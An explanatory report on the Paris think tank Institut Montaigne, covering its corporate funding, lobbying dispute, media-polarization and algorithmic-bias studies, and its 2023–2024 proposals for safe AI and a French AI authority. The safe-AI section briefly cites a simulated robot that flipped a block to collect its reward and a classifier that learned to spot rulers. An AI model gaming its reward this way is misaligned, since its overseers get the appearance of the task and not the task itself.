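# Institut Montaigne's work on digital policy and artificial intelligence

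## The institute, its technology staff and its place among French policy bodies

Institut Montaigne is a private think tank in Paris that studies public policy and publishes proposals for changing it. Claude Bébéar, who built the insurer AXA into a global company, founded it in 2000 with the backing of 16 companies, and companies still provide nearly all its funding. Technology is one of its many subjects, which also include schools, hospitals, defence, the economy and foreign affairs. Since the 2010s the institute has published on data, online platforms, disinformation, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), digital infrastructure and the use of AI in business. Its writers are mostly policy analysts and outside experts rather than laboratory scientists. They argue for what governments or companies should do, based largely on interviews, official statistics and other people's research.

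According to Institut Montaigne's brochure on its work in 2023, Bébéar believed that public policy should not be left to professional politicians and that business could fund non-partisan analysis as a kind of philanthropy. Henri de Castries, another former head of AXA, has chaired the institute since 2015. Under him it set up programmes on Asia and Europe and began testing policies locally, including a mental-health scheme in the Yvelines, west of Paris. Laurent Bigorgne, who had run the institute day to day as director since 2011, resigned in 2022 after a colleague filed a criminal complaint against him. Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt, who had worked at McKinsey, Dassault Systèmes and Naval Group, replaced him. Lanez and Mathieu (2025), in *La convalescence sans fin de l'Institut Montaigne*, described poor visibility, a string of departures, rejected papers and complaints that the new director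 was too timid.

### Budget and members

The latest budget figure the institute has given is €7 million, for 2023. *Think tanks*, a critical survey of ten French think tanks by Observatoire des multinationales, a group that monitors large companies, lists the institute's 2021 budget as €7.53 million, the highest in the survey.

Institut Montaigne charges member companies a yearly fee based on their turnover. Its *Membership* page of April 2026 lists a fee of €21,000 for a turnover under €150 million, €37,000 for one up to €760 million and €68,000 above that. Companies can deduct 60% of the fee from their corporate tax, so the top fee costs a member €27,200 and the French treasury €40,800. No member may give more than 1.2% of the institute's budget, or €84,000 on a budget of €7 million. That cap is well above the top fee, so the fee scale is the tighter limit for an ordinary member.

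The institute says it has more than 200 members, a total that includes individual donors. Its membership page lists about 160 organisations. Its 2023 brochure gave a total of 200 companies and named about 180 organisations. Airbus, Air France-KLM and Cisco are no longer listed. Google, Amazon and Microsoft appear on both lists, and Meta has joined since the brochure. If each of those four pays the top fee, together they provide €272,000, just under 4% of a €7 million budget. French and other European technology companies also pay, including Orange, Capgemini, Dassault Systèmes and SAP, and their interests often conflict with those of the American firms on questions such as cloud computing.

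The institute describes its funding as private, but there is at least one exception. The institute leads CHIPDIPLO, an 18-month project on Europe's semiconductor strategy, and the European Commission co-funds it, according to Institut Montaigne's *How can France become a leader in innovation?* page.

### From subject to publication

Many of the institute's subjects first come up in its "watch groups". It had seven in 2023, including one on the technological future and another on economic security. Staff run the groups, and people from companies, government and research take part in confidential discussions. The defence group had about thirty participants. Once the institute has decided on a study, the authors interview outside experts. Institut Montaigne reports that it consulted 518 experts and published 30 studies in 2023, or roughly 17 experts per study. Internal and external committees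 then review the text. A 14-member board oversees this work, meets six times a year and is responsible for the editorial line.

The institute publishes its work in several formats. An explanatory note gives the background to a subject, and an issue note sets out what is at stake in it to start a debate. Most of the institute's operational proposals on AI appear as action notes (*notes d'action*). An action note covers one specific issue, usually has one to three authors, and recommends steps that a ministry or a company could carry out. Reports are longer, and a working group prepares each one, looking for long-term solutions. The institute also runs "special operations" for work that does not fit into a paper, such as opinion barometers, costings and local pilots. For the 2022 presidential election, it planned one to analyse the main candidates' programmes.

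Timing and press coverage matter as much as the format. On 6 May 2020, the business daily *Les Échos* ran an exclusive on the institute's note on working hours at six in the morning. The news agency AFP followed shortly before 12:30, and Observatoire des multinationales counted 15 newspapers that covered the note in five hours.

Three groups of people write for the institute, so it is not always obvious whose views a text expresses. Resident staff work there full time and numbered about 40 in 2023, including administrators and press officers. Associated experts, whom the institute calls fellows or senior fellows, write for it while holding another post and numbered about 30. External contributors write for *Expressions*, the institute's comment platform, which published 289 articles in 2023. According to a notice on the institute's *Les contributeurs extérieurs* page, these contributors do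 not speak for the institute and their positions are strictly personal. A few of them work for member firms: the page lists a managing director of the Boston Consulting Group, a cybersecurity partner at the consultancy Wavestone and a partner at the law firm August Debouzy. The notice does not explain how the institute chooses whom to publish.

### The technology staff

As of mid-2026, few people have held technology posts at the institute or advised it on technology as fellows.

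- Théophile Lenoir: on the staff from September 2017; sources differ on whether he left in 2021 or in November 2022.
- Milo Rignell: led the work on technology from 2022.
- Tom David: from February 2023, policy officer for technological foresight.
- Louise Frion: from February 2024, project manager for new technology; since departed.
- Luna Vauchelle: from January 2025, project officer for new technologies.
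- Constantine Gelez: research assistant from September 2025, project manager from January 2026.
- Charleyne Biondi: associated expert on digital policy, in the 2023 brochure and still on the institute's list in June 2025.
- Stephen Shibel: resident expert in 2026.

In May 2026 Vauchelle and Gelez held the two project posts, and only Vauchelle's was wholly about technology. Gelez divides her time between new technologies, the organisation of the state and a project on the 2026 municipal elections, according to Institut Montaigne's *Constantine Gelez* page. The team was no bigger in 2023, when the institute's brochure listed David and Frion for technology policy on a permanent staff of about 40.

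People do not stay long either. Lenoir stayed the longest of those listed, at four or five years. Rignell was already a non-resident fellow by the time of the 2023 brochure, and Frion's post lasted at most 28 months. But some keep a connection after leaving the staff. Institut Montaigne's *Our experts* page still listed both Lenoir and Rignell as fellows in June 2025, which may be one reason the dates for Lenoir's departure differ.

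Frion, Vauchelle and Gelez trained in business, public policy and the social sciences. Frion studied at the business school EMLyon and took a master's in public affairs. She then worked at the bank Lazard, the French Treasury, the office of the junior minister for digital affairs and Capgemini's consulting arm, according to Institut Montaigne's *Louise Frion* page. Vauchelle graduated from the business school HEC and from Sciences Po's school of public affairs, and had worked at the national audit office and the justice ministry, according to Institut Montaigne's *Luna Vauchelle* page. Gelez is a student at ESSEC, another business school, after preparatory classes in literature and social sciences. None of the three profiles lists a degree in computer science or engineering.

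This profile is normal for a think tank and suits work on how ministries and companies make decisions. But it means the technical content of a paper has to come from interviewees, co-authors or the working groups, which include members' employees. With so few posts and such short stays, the institute can lose much of its knowledge of a subject when one person leaves.

### Four other French voices

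Institut Montaigne differs most sharply from the state's own advisory council on digital policy. The French government created the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum) in 2011 to advise it on digital matters, and in 2025 replaced it with a council on AI and digital matters, CIANum. The government names the members and the state pays for the secretariat. Ministers can ask such a council for opinions and reports, whereas Institut Montaigne has to get their attention through the press and its contacts. But a state council depends on whoever is in office. In December 2017 the government asked CNNum to drop a newly appointed member, the journalist and activist Rokhaya Diallo, and the chair, Marie Ekeland, resigned along with most of the council. People do move between the institute and the state body. Gilles Babinet, the institute's adviser on digital issues, became vice-president of CNNum in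 2018.

Renaissance Numérique is more similar to Institut Montaigne. It too is a non-profit association whose members include companies, among them large online platforms, and it publishes reports and position papers and organises debates. Unlike Institut Montaigne, it works only on digital matters.

Ifri, the French institute of international relations, is about the same size as Institut Montaigne. Thierry de Montbrial, still its president, founded it in 1979, according to the biographical note in de Montbrial and Gomart (2024). The state has granted it the status of a foundation of public utility, and it approaches technology mainly as a matter of rivalry between states. According to its *Support independent French research* page, Ifri relies largely on private donors and has more than 90 partner companies and organisations in 2026. Observatoire des multinationales attributes €1.48 million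 of Ifri's €7.10 million budget in 2021, about a fifth, to the state. The oil company Total gave Ifri €373,000 in 2020, equal to about 5% of its 2021 budget. That share is more than four times the maximum that Institut Montaigne allows any member.

The Institut Jacques Delors works on European integration and is far smaller, with an income of €1.70 million in 2021. A third of that, €562,136, came from the European Commission, whose policies it studies. In 2022, 15% of its income came from Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate fund. Institut Jacques Delors (2026) nonetheless reports more than a hundred publications for 2025. That number is hard to compare with Institut Montaigne's 30 studies and 289 articles in 2023 because the two bodies do not count the same things.

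Each of these bodies has funders with an interest in what it publishes. Institut Montaigne has more funders than Ifri or the Institut Jacques Delors, but nearly all of its funders are companies.

### The dispute over independence

A cap of 1.2% makes it hard for any one company to buy a conclusion. It does much less to limit the influence of interests that most members share, such as lower business taxes or lighter regulation, which are the critics' main concern. Observatoire des multinationales argues that think tanks help companies mainly by influencing which subjects are debated, what data is used and which options count as reasonable. In the institute's case, it points first to the board, whose 14 members at the time of the survey all worked for large companies or advised them. Eight had also spent part of their careers in public service. The survey also quotes Bernard de La Rochefoucauld,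 the institute's honorary president, who said in 2011 that member companies no doubt hoped the business climate would improve if politicians took up the institute's ideas. Antoine Schwartz, a political scientist also quoted in the survey, sees corporate funding less as a direct dependence than as an invisible ideological border.

One of the survey's examples comes from digital policy. France chose to give people who work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo a "social dialogue" with the companies instead of additional rights, and later defended that position in Brussels. The survey traces the idea to Institut Montaigne. Neither Uber nor Deliveroo is on the institute's 2023 or 2026 member lists, though these may be too late to show who was paying when it made the proposal. On this evidence, the example fits a general sympathy with business better than a service to a paying member.

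The institute's answer rests on its ethics charter, in which Institut Montaigne (2023) declares that it represents no private economic interest and accepts no specific influence. The charter adds that many companies of all sizes fund the institute, that its governing bodies alone set the programme, and that it works out its positions collectively. Its critics acknowledge that it forbids a practice some French think tanks allow, in which a company pays for a study on a subject close to its business. The cigarette maker Philip Morris, for example, paid for a 2021 study of illegal tobacco by the think tank Fondapol.

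The institute has also gone to court over whether it must register as a lobbyist. French law requires lobbyists to register with the transparency authority, the HATVP, and to declare their activities. A private organisation must do so if someone in it spends more than half of their time trying to influence public decisions, or contacts officials for that purpose at least ten times in a year. Between March 2022 and January 2023 the HATVP wrote three times asking the institute to register or else disclose its contacts with officials. The institute refused, and in April 2023 the HATVP sent it a formal notice of breach. The institute took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, arguing that it defends no particular interest and does not try to influence public decisions as a main or regular activity. It also argued that registration would be costly, damage its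 standing as an independent voice and expose its confidential sources.

In *Institut Montaigne* (2024), the Conseil d'État held that a body which does research for publication is not a lobbyist merely because it regularly meets officials and promotes its proposals to them. It annulled the part of the HATVP's guidelines that had treated such contact as sufficient. But a think tank does fall under the law if its funding, its governance and the way it carries out its studies show that it pursues an interest, and if it also tries to influence decisions as a main or regular activity. The court did not apply this test to Institut Montaigne, so it remains open whether the institute defends an interest in the legal sense. The court dismissed the challenges to the three letters and the notice of breach because these were only preparatory steps, which cannot be contested in court. According to the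 HATVP's *Représentation d'intérêts et transparence* (2025), the authority then rewrote its guidelines and contacted the think tanks already on its register, some of which might no longer need to be there.

Institut Montaigne told the court that influencing public decisions was not a regular part of its work, which is hard to reconcile with its own publicity. One page of its 2023 brochure is headed "Institut Montaigne Shapes European Legislation", and the next example credits its recommendations with a significant influence on the EU's semiconductor law. Trying to influence laws is compatible with independence, and many campaigning charities do it openly.

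Critics have shown who funds the institute and who sits on its board, which establishes that influence is possible, and the institute has shown that it has rules against influence, but neither kind of evidence settles whether influence occurs. Comparing the recommendations in its digital papers with what its members want would help. Companies that lobby in France must declare the aims of their lobbying to the HATVP, so members' positions are partly on record. The useful cases are proposals that would cost members money or restrict their freedom. Rignell's call for a French AI authority is worth checking, since Google and Microsoft, both members, develop the kind of systems such a body would deal with. If the institute goes against its members about as often as CNNum or the Institut Jacques Delors does on the same questions, its claim to independence looks sound. If it does so only where the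 members disagree among themselves, for instance over American and European cloud providers, the critics have the stronger case.

The charge of framing depends on subjects that the institute never takes up, and these are harder to test. Evidence would have to come from the minutes of the board and the watch groups, and from drafts that the institute turned down or changed, all of which are private. The Sénat's *Qui finance l'intérêt général ?* (2026) notes that any body that receives more than €153,000 a year in donations must publish certified accounts. The institute's are available for 2022, but they can show only how much money came in, not why one study went ahead and another did not.

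## Data, platforms, disinformation and algorithmic bias: the work up to 2022

### Gilles Babinet, from competitiveness to regulation

The institute's early digital studies dealt mostly with competitiveness, and the entrepreneur Gilles Babinet wrote or co-chaired several of them. In April 2011 he became the first president of the national digital council (CNNum). He left after 14 months, and in 2012 Fleur Pellerin, the minister for digital affairs, appointed him France's Digital Champion, a representative to the European Commission. He returned to the council in 2018 as vice-president and became co-president in 2021. Because he both advised the institute and helped to lead the council, agreement between the two in those years is weak evidence that either reached its views independently.

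Gilles Babinet's study *For a Digital "New Deal"* treated digital technology as a way to make the French economy more competitive. It proposed structural change in the financing of innovation, the modernisation of public services, and education and health. He also co-chaired a taskforce on big data and connected objects, which expected the internet to grow next by linking people, processes, data and things. Another taskforce looked at how universities could use digital tools to teach better and get more students into work. In 2021 he contributed to a study of innovation that the institute produced with the consultancy Accenture. According to his summary, France had 19 start-ups worth more than €1 billion, up from three in 2017, while the United Kingdom had 31. According to the study, a lack of diversity in talent and a gap between research and business were holding France back.

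Babinet also wrote a paper on digital sovereignty for the institute in about 2017. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Mission d’information de la Conférence des Présidents* (2021), he told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2021 that, in the short term, people should weigh risks against benefits and be free to use the largest cloud providers' tools. He disagreed with the data protection authority, the CNIL, and with the Conseil d'État over the Health Data Hub, a national health data platform that Microsoft then hosted. In the long term, he wanted a strong industrial policy that covered cybersecurity, microprocessors and education. His short-term position suits Microsoft, which the institute lists as a member, although Babinet told the inquiry that he was speaking for himself.

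By February 2024 he was more sceptical about industrial policy. At a seminar recorded in OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), he said it was unrealistic to tell Europeans they would manufacture chips again. He counted one success, Airbus, in 70 years of European industrial plans. The institute, by contrast, takes credit for influencing the EU's semiconductor law.

At the same seminar, Babinet said that digital technology had brought no productivity gains since the late 1990s and that AI might finally do so by joining up data that companies and departments keep apart. He expected this to take time, since the combustion engine took 50 years to spread. He trusted law more than ethics, because a company's ethics committee will not go beyond the company's interests. But he thought the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, had cost very small firms far too much. He put the loss at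 one point of EU GDP, a very large figure for which the seminar record gives no source.

He went further on 4 June 2025, before the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records his admission that he had long been wrong to believe the internet would strengthen democracy. He now blamed the advertising model of social networks, which rewards traffic over the quality of debate, and expected AI to make manipulation cheaper. He thought Europe had laws against this but that the Commission was hesitating to impose fines for fear of a confrontation with the United States. He also wanted to add provisions to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to let users replace a platform's recommendation algorithm with one of their choice, as Mastodon and Bluesky already do. The DSA only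 requires very large platforms to offer one feed that does not rely on profiling.

His views on industry had changed less. He thought it was too late for Europe to build rivals to the existing social networks, but saw an opportunity for new ones based on AI if Europe unified its capital markets and its rules. As part of this argument, he wrongly told the deputies that American states may not legislate on the internet. The institute's own 2020 report on algorithms describes state laws on hiring software in Illinois and on personal data in California.

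### Théophile Lenoir and the media polarization study

Théophile Lenoir came from media studies rather than business. At the London School of Economics and the University of Southern California, he wrote dissertations on Spotify's algorithms and on how a platform's designers deal with bias. He joined the institute as a policy officer, according to the World Economic Forum's *Théophile Lenoir* page, and later ran its digital programme. In his CV, he lists disinformation, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and the social rights of platform workers among the programme's subjects. For the first half of 2022, he coordinated a group of research organisations that monitored disinformation during the French elections. That October, he began a doctorate in Milan on how journalists and scientists who help regulate social media differ in their understanding of objectivity.

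The programme's most ambitious research under Lenoir was *Media Polarization “À la française”?* (2019), a study of whether the French media were splitting into hostile camps as the American media had. Bruno Patino, dean of the journalism school at Sciences Po, and Ethan Zuckerman, director of the MIT Center for Civic Media, chaired the taskforce. Researchers at Sciences Po's médialab and Zuckerman's centre collected and analysed the data.

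They began with a hand-made list of 420 French media sources, which the newspaper *Le Monde* had compiled and the journalism school had extended. It ran from national dailies and broadcasters to blogs and conspiracy sites. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, collected the links in their articles. Of the 420 sources, 391 linked to another source or received a link from one. An algorithm then sorted the sites into four groups with similar linking patterns, without regard to their politics. The Core holds the main newspapers, broadcasters and magazines, from *Libération* on the left to *Le Figaro* on the right. The Ring holds more partisan outlets from both sides, including the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The Satellites are mostly far-right, conspiracy and alternative-health sites, and the Niche group contains local papers and magazines.

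| Citing group | Cites Core | Cites Ring | Cites Niche | Cites Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2,889 | 206 | 845 | 66 |
| Ring | 1,261 | 210 | 335 | 154 |
| Niche | 1,094 | 18 | 610 | 15 |
| Satellites | 3,215 | 654 | 819 | 1,955 |

Satellite sites cited the Core 3,215 times, while Core media cited Satellites 66 times, under 2% of all the citations they made. The report twice says the Core "never" cites Satellites, which overstates a strong result. Even sites hostile to the established press directed almost half of their citations to it.

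The researchers also collected 52 million tweets over six months that linked to articles from these sites. They mapped the sites, placing two close together if many of the same users shared both. They also identified the supporters of 20 politicians, counting anyone who had retweeted a politician at least three times in three months. Supporters of Emmanuel Macron, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon shared mainstream media in roughly equal volume but differed in what else they shared.

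For the American side, the taskforce relied on a 2017 study from Harvard and MIT, which found a left-right split inside the established media, with Fox News set against CNN. The study also found that newer sites such as Breitbart pulled the conservative side further from the centre. In France the taskforce found no such split within the Core. It saw the divide as vertical, between "institutionalists" and "anti-elites". Coverage of the yellow vests, the protest movement that began in late 2018, fitted this reading. In 65,000 articles, Core media concentrated on what the protests meant for the government, the parties and the police, while Ring and Satellite media gave priority to the protesters' values and demands.

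The evidence for a vertical divide is weaker than the evidence that the Core held together. People who shared the left-wing Ring outlets also shared mainstream ones, while people who shared the right-wing Ring outlets also shared far-right and conspiracy sites. This looks much like the lopsided American pattern, as the taskforce noted. At least on Twitter, part of the French divide was between the far right and everyone else.

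The taskforce stated most of the limits of using links as a measure. A link shows attention but not approval, since a site may cite an article to attack it. The study grouped Euronews with right-wing media because it had linked to RT, Sputnik and the conservative weekly *Valeurs actuelles*. The links also cover a single moment, so they cannot show whether the divide was growing. Only 24% of people in France used Twitter, and a few very active users can make a site look popular there, as they did for the far-right site Fdesouche. The study left out YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and Snapchat. Television may be the largest gap, since about three in four French people used it for daily news. The study placed the news channel CNews in the Core because of the links on its website, and did not include anything its presenters said on air.

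A later academic paper from the project, *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem*, also concluded that France was less polarized than the United States. It added that dubious stories spread widely only when influential politicians or media pick them up from the fringe. If so, the choices of large newsrooms matter more than the number of conspiracy sites.

In July 2020 Lenoir and I. Boyer published a shorter note, *Information Manipulations Around Covid-19: France Under Attack*, which Tech Policy Press' *Théophile Lenoir* page lists among his main works. The title's focus on an attack marks a change of emphasis from a year earlier, when the institute had warned against reducing the problem to "fake news" and argued that politicians like to concentrate on malicious actors because culprits are easy to name and punish. Lenoir and Boyer later coordinated the 2022 election report.

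### The 2020 report on algorithmic bias

The institute's next large digital project concerned discrimination by software. Anne Bouverot and Thierry Delaporte announced it in *Algorithms, Data and Bias*, arguing that human decisions have always been biased, so nobody should expect algorithms to be different. Bouverot chaired the electronics company Technicolor and Fondation Abeona, a foundation concerned with AI and society. Delaporte was then chief operating officer of Capgemini, a member company of the institute. Tanya Perelmuter, also of Abeona, was the general rapporteur. The taskforce held about forty interviews and built on Télécom Paris' *Algorithms* (2019), a study by four university researchers on where bias comes from and how far it can be corrected.

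Institut Montaigne's *Algorithms* (2020) uses "algorithmic bias" for two things. Technical bias is the average gap between what an algorithm predicts and the true value. A program that recognises oaks less often than birches has a technical bias but doesn't discriminate against anyone. Societal bias is the reproduction of existing social prejudice, and even a very accurate program can have it. The distinction matters because technical bias makes a product worse, which gives developers a commercial reason to remove it, whereas societal bias can improve results. For example, an advertiser may get more clicks by following stereotypes.

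Amazon's recruitment software shows how the second kind arises. In 2015 the company began using a program, trained on ten years of résumés, that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Most of the managers Amazon had hired in that time were men. The program learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to favour words such as "executed" and "captured", which men use more often. It gave poor scores to qualified women and recommended underqualified men, and Amazon soon stopped using it.

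How could a company have detected this? The report describes three standards of fairness, using the example of university admissions:

- **Anti-classification:** the algorithm does not use gender at all.
- **Classification parity:** it makes the same proportion of errors for women and men. If Ŷ = 1 means that the university admits a student, Y = 0 that the student lacks the required level, and A is gender, then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = woman) must equal P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = man).
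- **Calibration:** among students with similar grades and abilities, admission does not depend on gender. Statisticians usually mean something else by the word, namely that a given score predicts the same real success rate in every group.

The first standard would not have prevented the bias in Amazon's program, which could infer gender from the wording of a résumé. The second would have detected that the program accepted underqualified men. But as the report states it, the second standard counts only people wrongly accepted. Amazon's program also wrongly rejected qualified women, so a proper test would need to measure both error rates.

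According to the report, treating individuals alike and treating groups alike are mathematically incompatible, but this is true only when the groups differ on what the algorithm measures. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the pass mark, using one pass mark gives unequal admission rates, and equal rates require two pass marks. If 50 of each group score above it, one pass mark gives equal rates. When the two goals conflict, someone has to choose between them, and the taskforce wanted managers to make that choice openly instead of leaving it to engineers.

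Its main recommendation was "active fairness", under which developers would test algorithms for bias before use, much as drug companies test for side effects. The law would let them use sensitive data such as gender or religion only for these tests, on a sample of users and after notifying the CNIL. This departs from France's usual approach, which has tended to fight discrimination by not recording such differences. Active fairness would help least with bias based on ethnic origin, since French constitutional law forbids assigning people an ethnic identity. Other proposals included public test databases, training, company charters, more diverse teams and quality labels. High-risk algorithms, such as those that affect access to a job or a bank account, would be subject to stricter duties, a right of appeal and outside audits.

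The taskforce also rejected a general law on algorithmic bias and systematic checks by the state. It considered state checks impractical because the CNIL had 210 staff and carried out 310 audits in 2018, when some 80,000 organisations had to appoint a data protection officer. It opposed a law on the grounds that Europe had few proven instances of bias and that uses of algorithms differ too much from one sector to another. The argument about proven instances is partly circular. According to the report itself, the GDPR makes testing for bias harder, so a shortage of known cases may only reflect a shortage of tests. Companies that develop or buy algorithms, including many of the institute's members, had reason to welcome the absence of a law, though less reason to welcome compulsory testing, which would cost them money.

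### What EU law took up

The EU did pass a general law, the AI Act of 2024. It covers far more than bias, but several of its rules resemble the report's proposals. It sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment and credit scoring. Developers must test these systems before sale and examine the data for bias. The Act also lets them process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which is very close to active fairness. Developers check their own compliance for most high-risk systems, so the EU too avoided systematic state checks.

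The similarities between the report's proposals and EU policy do not show that the report influenced that policy. The report (Institut Montaigne, 2020) came out on 10 March 2020, a few weeks after the Commission published its own AI strategy, and it endorses the Commission's plan to concentrate on high-impact algorithms, so on that point the institute was following the Commission. The proposal on sensitive data is more likely to have come first, since the Commission did not present its draft of the AI Act until April 2021, but researchers elsewhere were making the same argument. Institut Montaigne also used the report to argue for controls on bias in the debate on the DSA. That law now requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, similar to the outside audits the taskforce wanted for high-risk algorithms.

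### The online course

The taskforce also wanted citizens to understand AI. It cited a survey in which 80% of French people thought algorithms were already a huge presence in their lives, but just over half admitted they did not know exactly what an algorithm was. In response, the institute launched Objectif IA (Destination AI in English), a free online introduction to AI, in 2020 with Fondation Abeona and the online school OpenClassrooms. It aimed to train 1% of the French population, roughly 670,000 people. Milo Rignell ran the course, and Perelmuter (2020), in *Algorithmes*, lists a seat on its scientific committee. CNNum later took up the same aim with Café IA, a programme of public discussions about AI. Babinet told the deputies in 2025 that he hoped its participants would one day help identify foreign interference, because the public would not trust a government agency to do it.

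## Safe AI and the proposal for a French AI authority, 2023 to 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the institute turned from biased algorithms to the safety of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. Milo Rignell wrote its two main papers on the subject, both action notes. In April 2023 he asked France to invest in safe AI, and in January 2024 he asked it to set up a national authority that would test AI models and eventually regulate them.

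### Milo Rignell and Tom David

Rignell studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, co-founded an online education company in 2015 and worked for another think tank. He joined Institut Montaigne in 2018 as chief of staff to the director, according to its *Milo Rignell* page. He then ran practical projects, including the online AI course, before taking over the digital work in 2022. He has since become a non-resident fellow.

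Tom David, who has a social sciences degree from the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Lyon, helped him. David had worked at the research centre of the gendarmerie's officer college and on crisis management for the prefect of the Yonne. According to Institut Montaigne's *Tom David* page, he also helped launch EffiSciences, an association founded in the ENS schools that trains science students in AI safety. He joined the institute as a research assistant, and it now lists him as an external contributor. The institute's pages list no later employer for either man.

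In the first note, Rignell thanks David for his help, and a box recommends EffiSciences as a partner in training safety researchers without mentioning that David helped launch it. The institute should have told its readers, though little was at stake, since the association would have helped with teaching and the note set aside no money for it.

### The 2023 argument for safe AI

Rignell's case in Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023) starts from how machine learning works. These systems learn statistical patterns from examples instead of following written rules, so even their designers cannot fully predict or explain what they do. One program for diagnosing skin tumours had learned to look for rulers, because doctors had more often placed a ruler beside malignant tumours in the training photographs. A few marks on a stop sign can make a car's software miss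 it. In another experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, but they rewarded it for raising one face of the red block, and it turned the block over instead of stacking it.

He thinks making the models bigger does not fix these faults, and cites TruthfulQA, a 2021 test on which larger language models were no more truthful than smaller ones. If safety requires new ideas rather than more chips and data, a competitor with less money has a chance.

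In 2021, private investment in AI was $52.9 billion in the United States, $17.2 billion in China and $6.4 billion in the EU. Rignell thought public money alone would not close the gap, because private laboratories by then ran nearly all the largest experiments.

But he believed that Europe was ahead on safety. The AI Act, then still a draft, would apply to foreign companies selling in Europe, and European bodies were writing the accompanying technical standards. France also had manufacturers used to proving that aircraft and power stations are safe, and the state had put nearly €100 million into trustworthy AI for such systems. Many researchers at the leading laboratories were unhappy that their employers put performance first, and might move. He concluded that safe AI was Europe's best way to compete.

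The note makes ten recommendations, of which these were the most concrete:

- A €100 million research project to build safe general-purpose AI, leading to one or two companies able to compete with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- A research centre on how to establish what people want and specify it for a machine, with €50 million to €100 million and staff from economics, philosophy and psychology as well as computing.
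- A regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test a system against the AI Act with little legal risk.
- A database of AI failures, modelled on the European register of civil aviation incidents.

Rignell also wanted the EU to apply its rules for high-risk systems to all general-purpose AI as far as possible, and the G20 to agree to ban systems that are not aligned with human interests.

### Would safety sell?

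There was good evidence that AI needed to be safer, but the argument that safety would bring a commercial advantage is much weaker, and Rignell himself raises the main objection. Under his seventh recommendation, he writes that safe models are at a natural disadvantage in a competitive market because they cost more, take longer to develop and need extra innovation. He proposes regulation as the remedy, but a rule that applies to every seller would only remove the disadvantage. European companies would gain an advantage only if they could comply more cheaply than American ones.

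Rignell gives little reason to expect that. An annex to the note describes North America as a leader on most research topics in safe AI. The region produced 75% of the papers at the main conference on fairness and transparency in 2021, against 17% for Europe and Central Asia. According to the annex, Anthropic, a company founded to do safety research, had raised over $700 million in less than a year, seven times the budget Rignell proposed for catching up. He also credits much of the recent progress of ChatGPT to training on human feedback, a safety technique that the American company OpenAI used to bring the model closer to what users wanted.

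His argument works better for AI inside physical machines. Airlines and railways cannot buy a system that nobody can certify, and French industry has extensive experience with certification. Even there, the results so far are modest. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, found real progress on trustworthy AI but mixed results on AI embedded in devices. It also counted about ten French companies working on generative AI, up from one in early 2023, and credited the state's support for generative AI and computing power.

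Another annex, on the pace of AI, is now mainly of historical interest. It reports a 2022 survey of 738 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would do more than 90% of tasks better than the median human by 2059. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The annex warns that researchers had underestimated progress, since every milestone reached so far had come sooner than they expected. That comparison is biased because it leaves out any overdue milestones, but the warning was sound, and the 2059 date does not reflect expectations today.

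### The 2024 proposal: a centre, then an authority

In Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), Rignell called for a new institution to regulate AI in France. In April 2023 he had expected the CNIL or another existing institution to become the regulator. By the time of the 2024 paper, the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had announced bodies to test advanced AI. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading AI companies had agreed to let several governments, including France's, test models before release. France had no team to do this testing, although it was due to host the next summit.

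He explains the need for testing by comparing AI with older industries. Carmakers and aircraft makers list the ways in which a product might fail and give each one a score:

criticality = frequency × severity × difficulty of detection

They then redesign the product or add checks until no score exceeds a set limit. This works for a product with one defined use, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and nobody yet had a systematic method for assessing one. AI companies were therefore writing their own rules. Anthropic, for example, had published a policy that required stricter precautions as its models became more dangerous. Rignell objected that companies still chose their own limits, and he wanted independent outsiders to do the assessment.

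The evaluation centre would come first, in the first half of 2024. Its three missions would be to test the most advanced models and inform the security services about them, to coordinate France's part in writing European and international standards, and to help French AI companies comply with the AI Act by providing a sandbox and taking on the cost. Rignell asked for at least 10 full-time posts for the sandbox and company support, and 40 to 50 for testing. He suggested building the centre around LNE, the national testing laboratory, which already had about 15 people evaluating AI.

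Under the proposal, Parliament would later turn the centre into an independent authority. The authority would keep the centre's staff and three missions, with a wider role in advising the government on law, and take on regulation as a fourth mission. It would supervise general-purpose AI directly and help existing regulators with AI built for a single use. Rignell wanted it to be independent because a government that hopes to lead in AI has a reason to play down the risks.

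He also promised that this would not mean "une énième entité publique" (yet another public body), since it would bring scattered experts together inside an existing structure. That is true of the centre but not of the authority, which would need its own law and legal status. LNE could not become the authority either, because it sells evaluation services and would be regulating its own customers.

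Rignell took nuclear safety as his model. At the time, France had a regulator, the ASN, with a budget of €68 million, and a separate institute for research and assessment, the IRSN, with €288 million. He used these budgets to argue that most of the money should go to expertise rather than enforcement. He called the comparison limited because AI had no dedicated infrastructure in France. Parliament voted in 2024 to merge the two bodies, and a single authority, the ASNR, replaced them on 1 January 2025. The merger ended the separation Rignell had described, but it brought the nuclear system closer to his own plan, which put regulators and experts in one organisation.

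### Who was consulted, and who stood to gain

The second note's acknowledgements list 46 people from outside the institute. They include the national coordinator for AI and officials from the president's office, the CNIL and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE), but nobody from LNE, although the plan depended on it. Several specialised in AI safety, among them Simeon Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Seventeen worked for companies on the member list at the back of the note, including four at Google or Google DeepMind.

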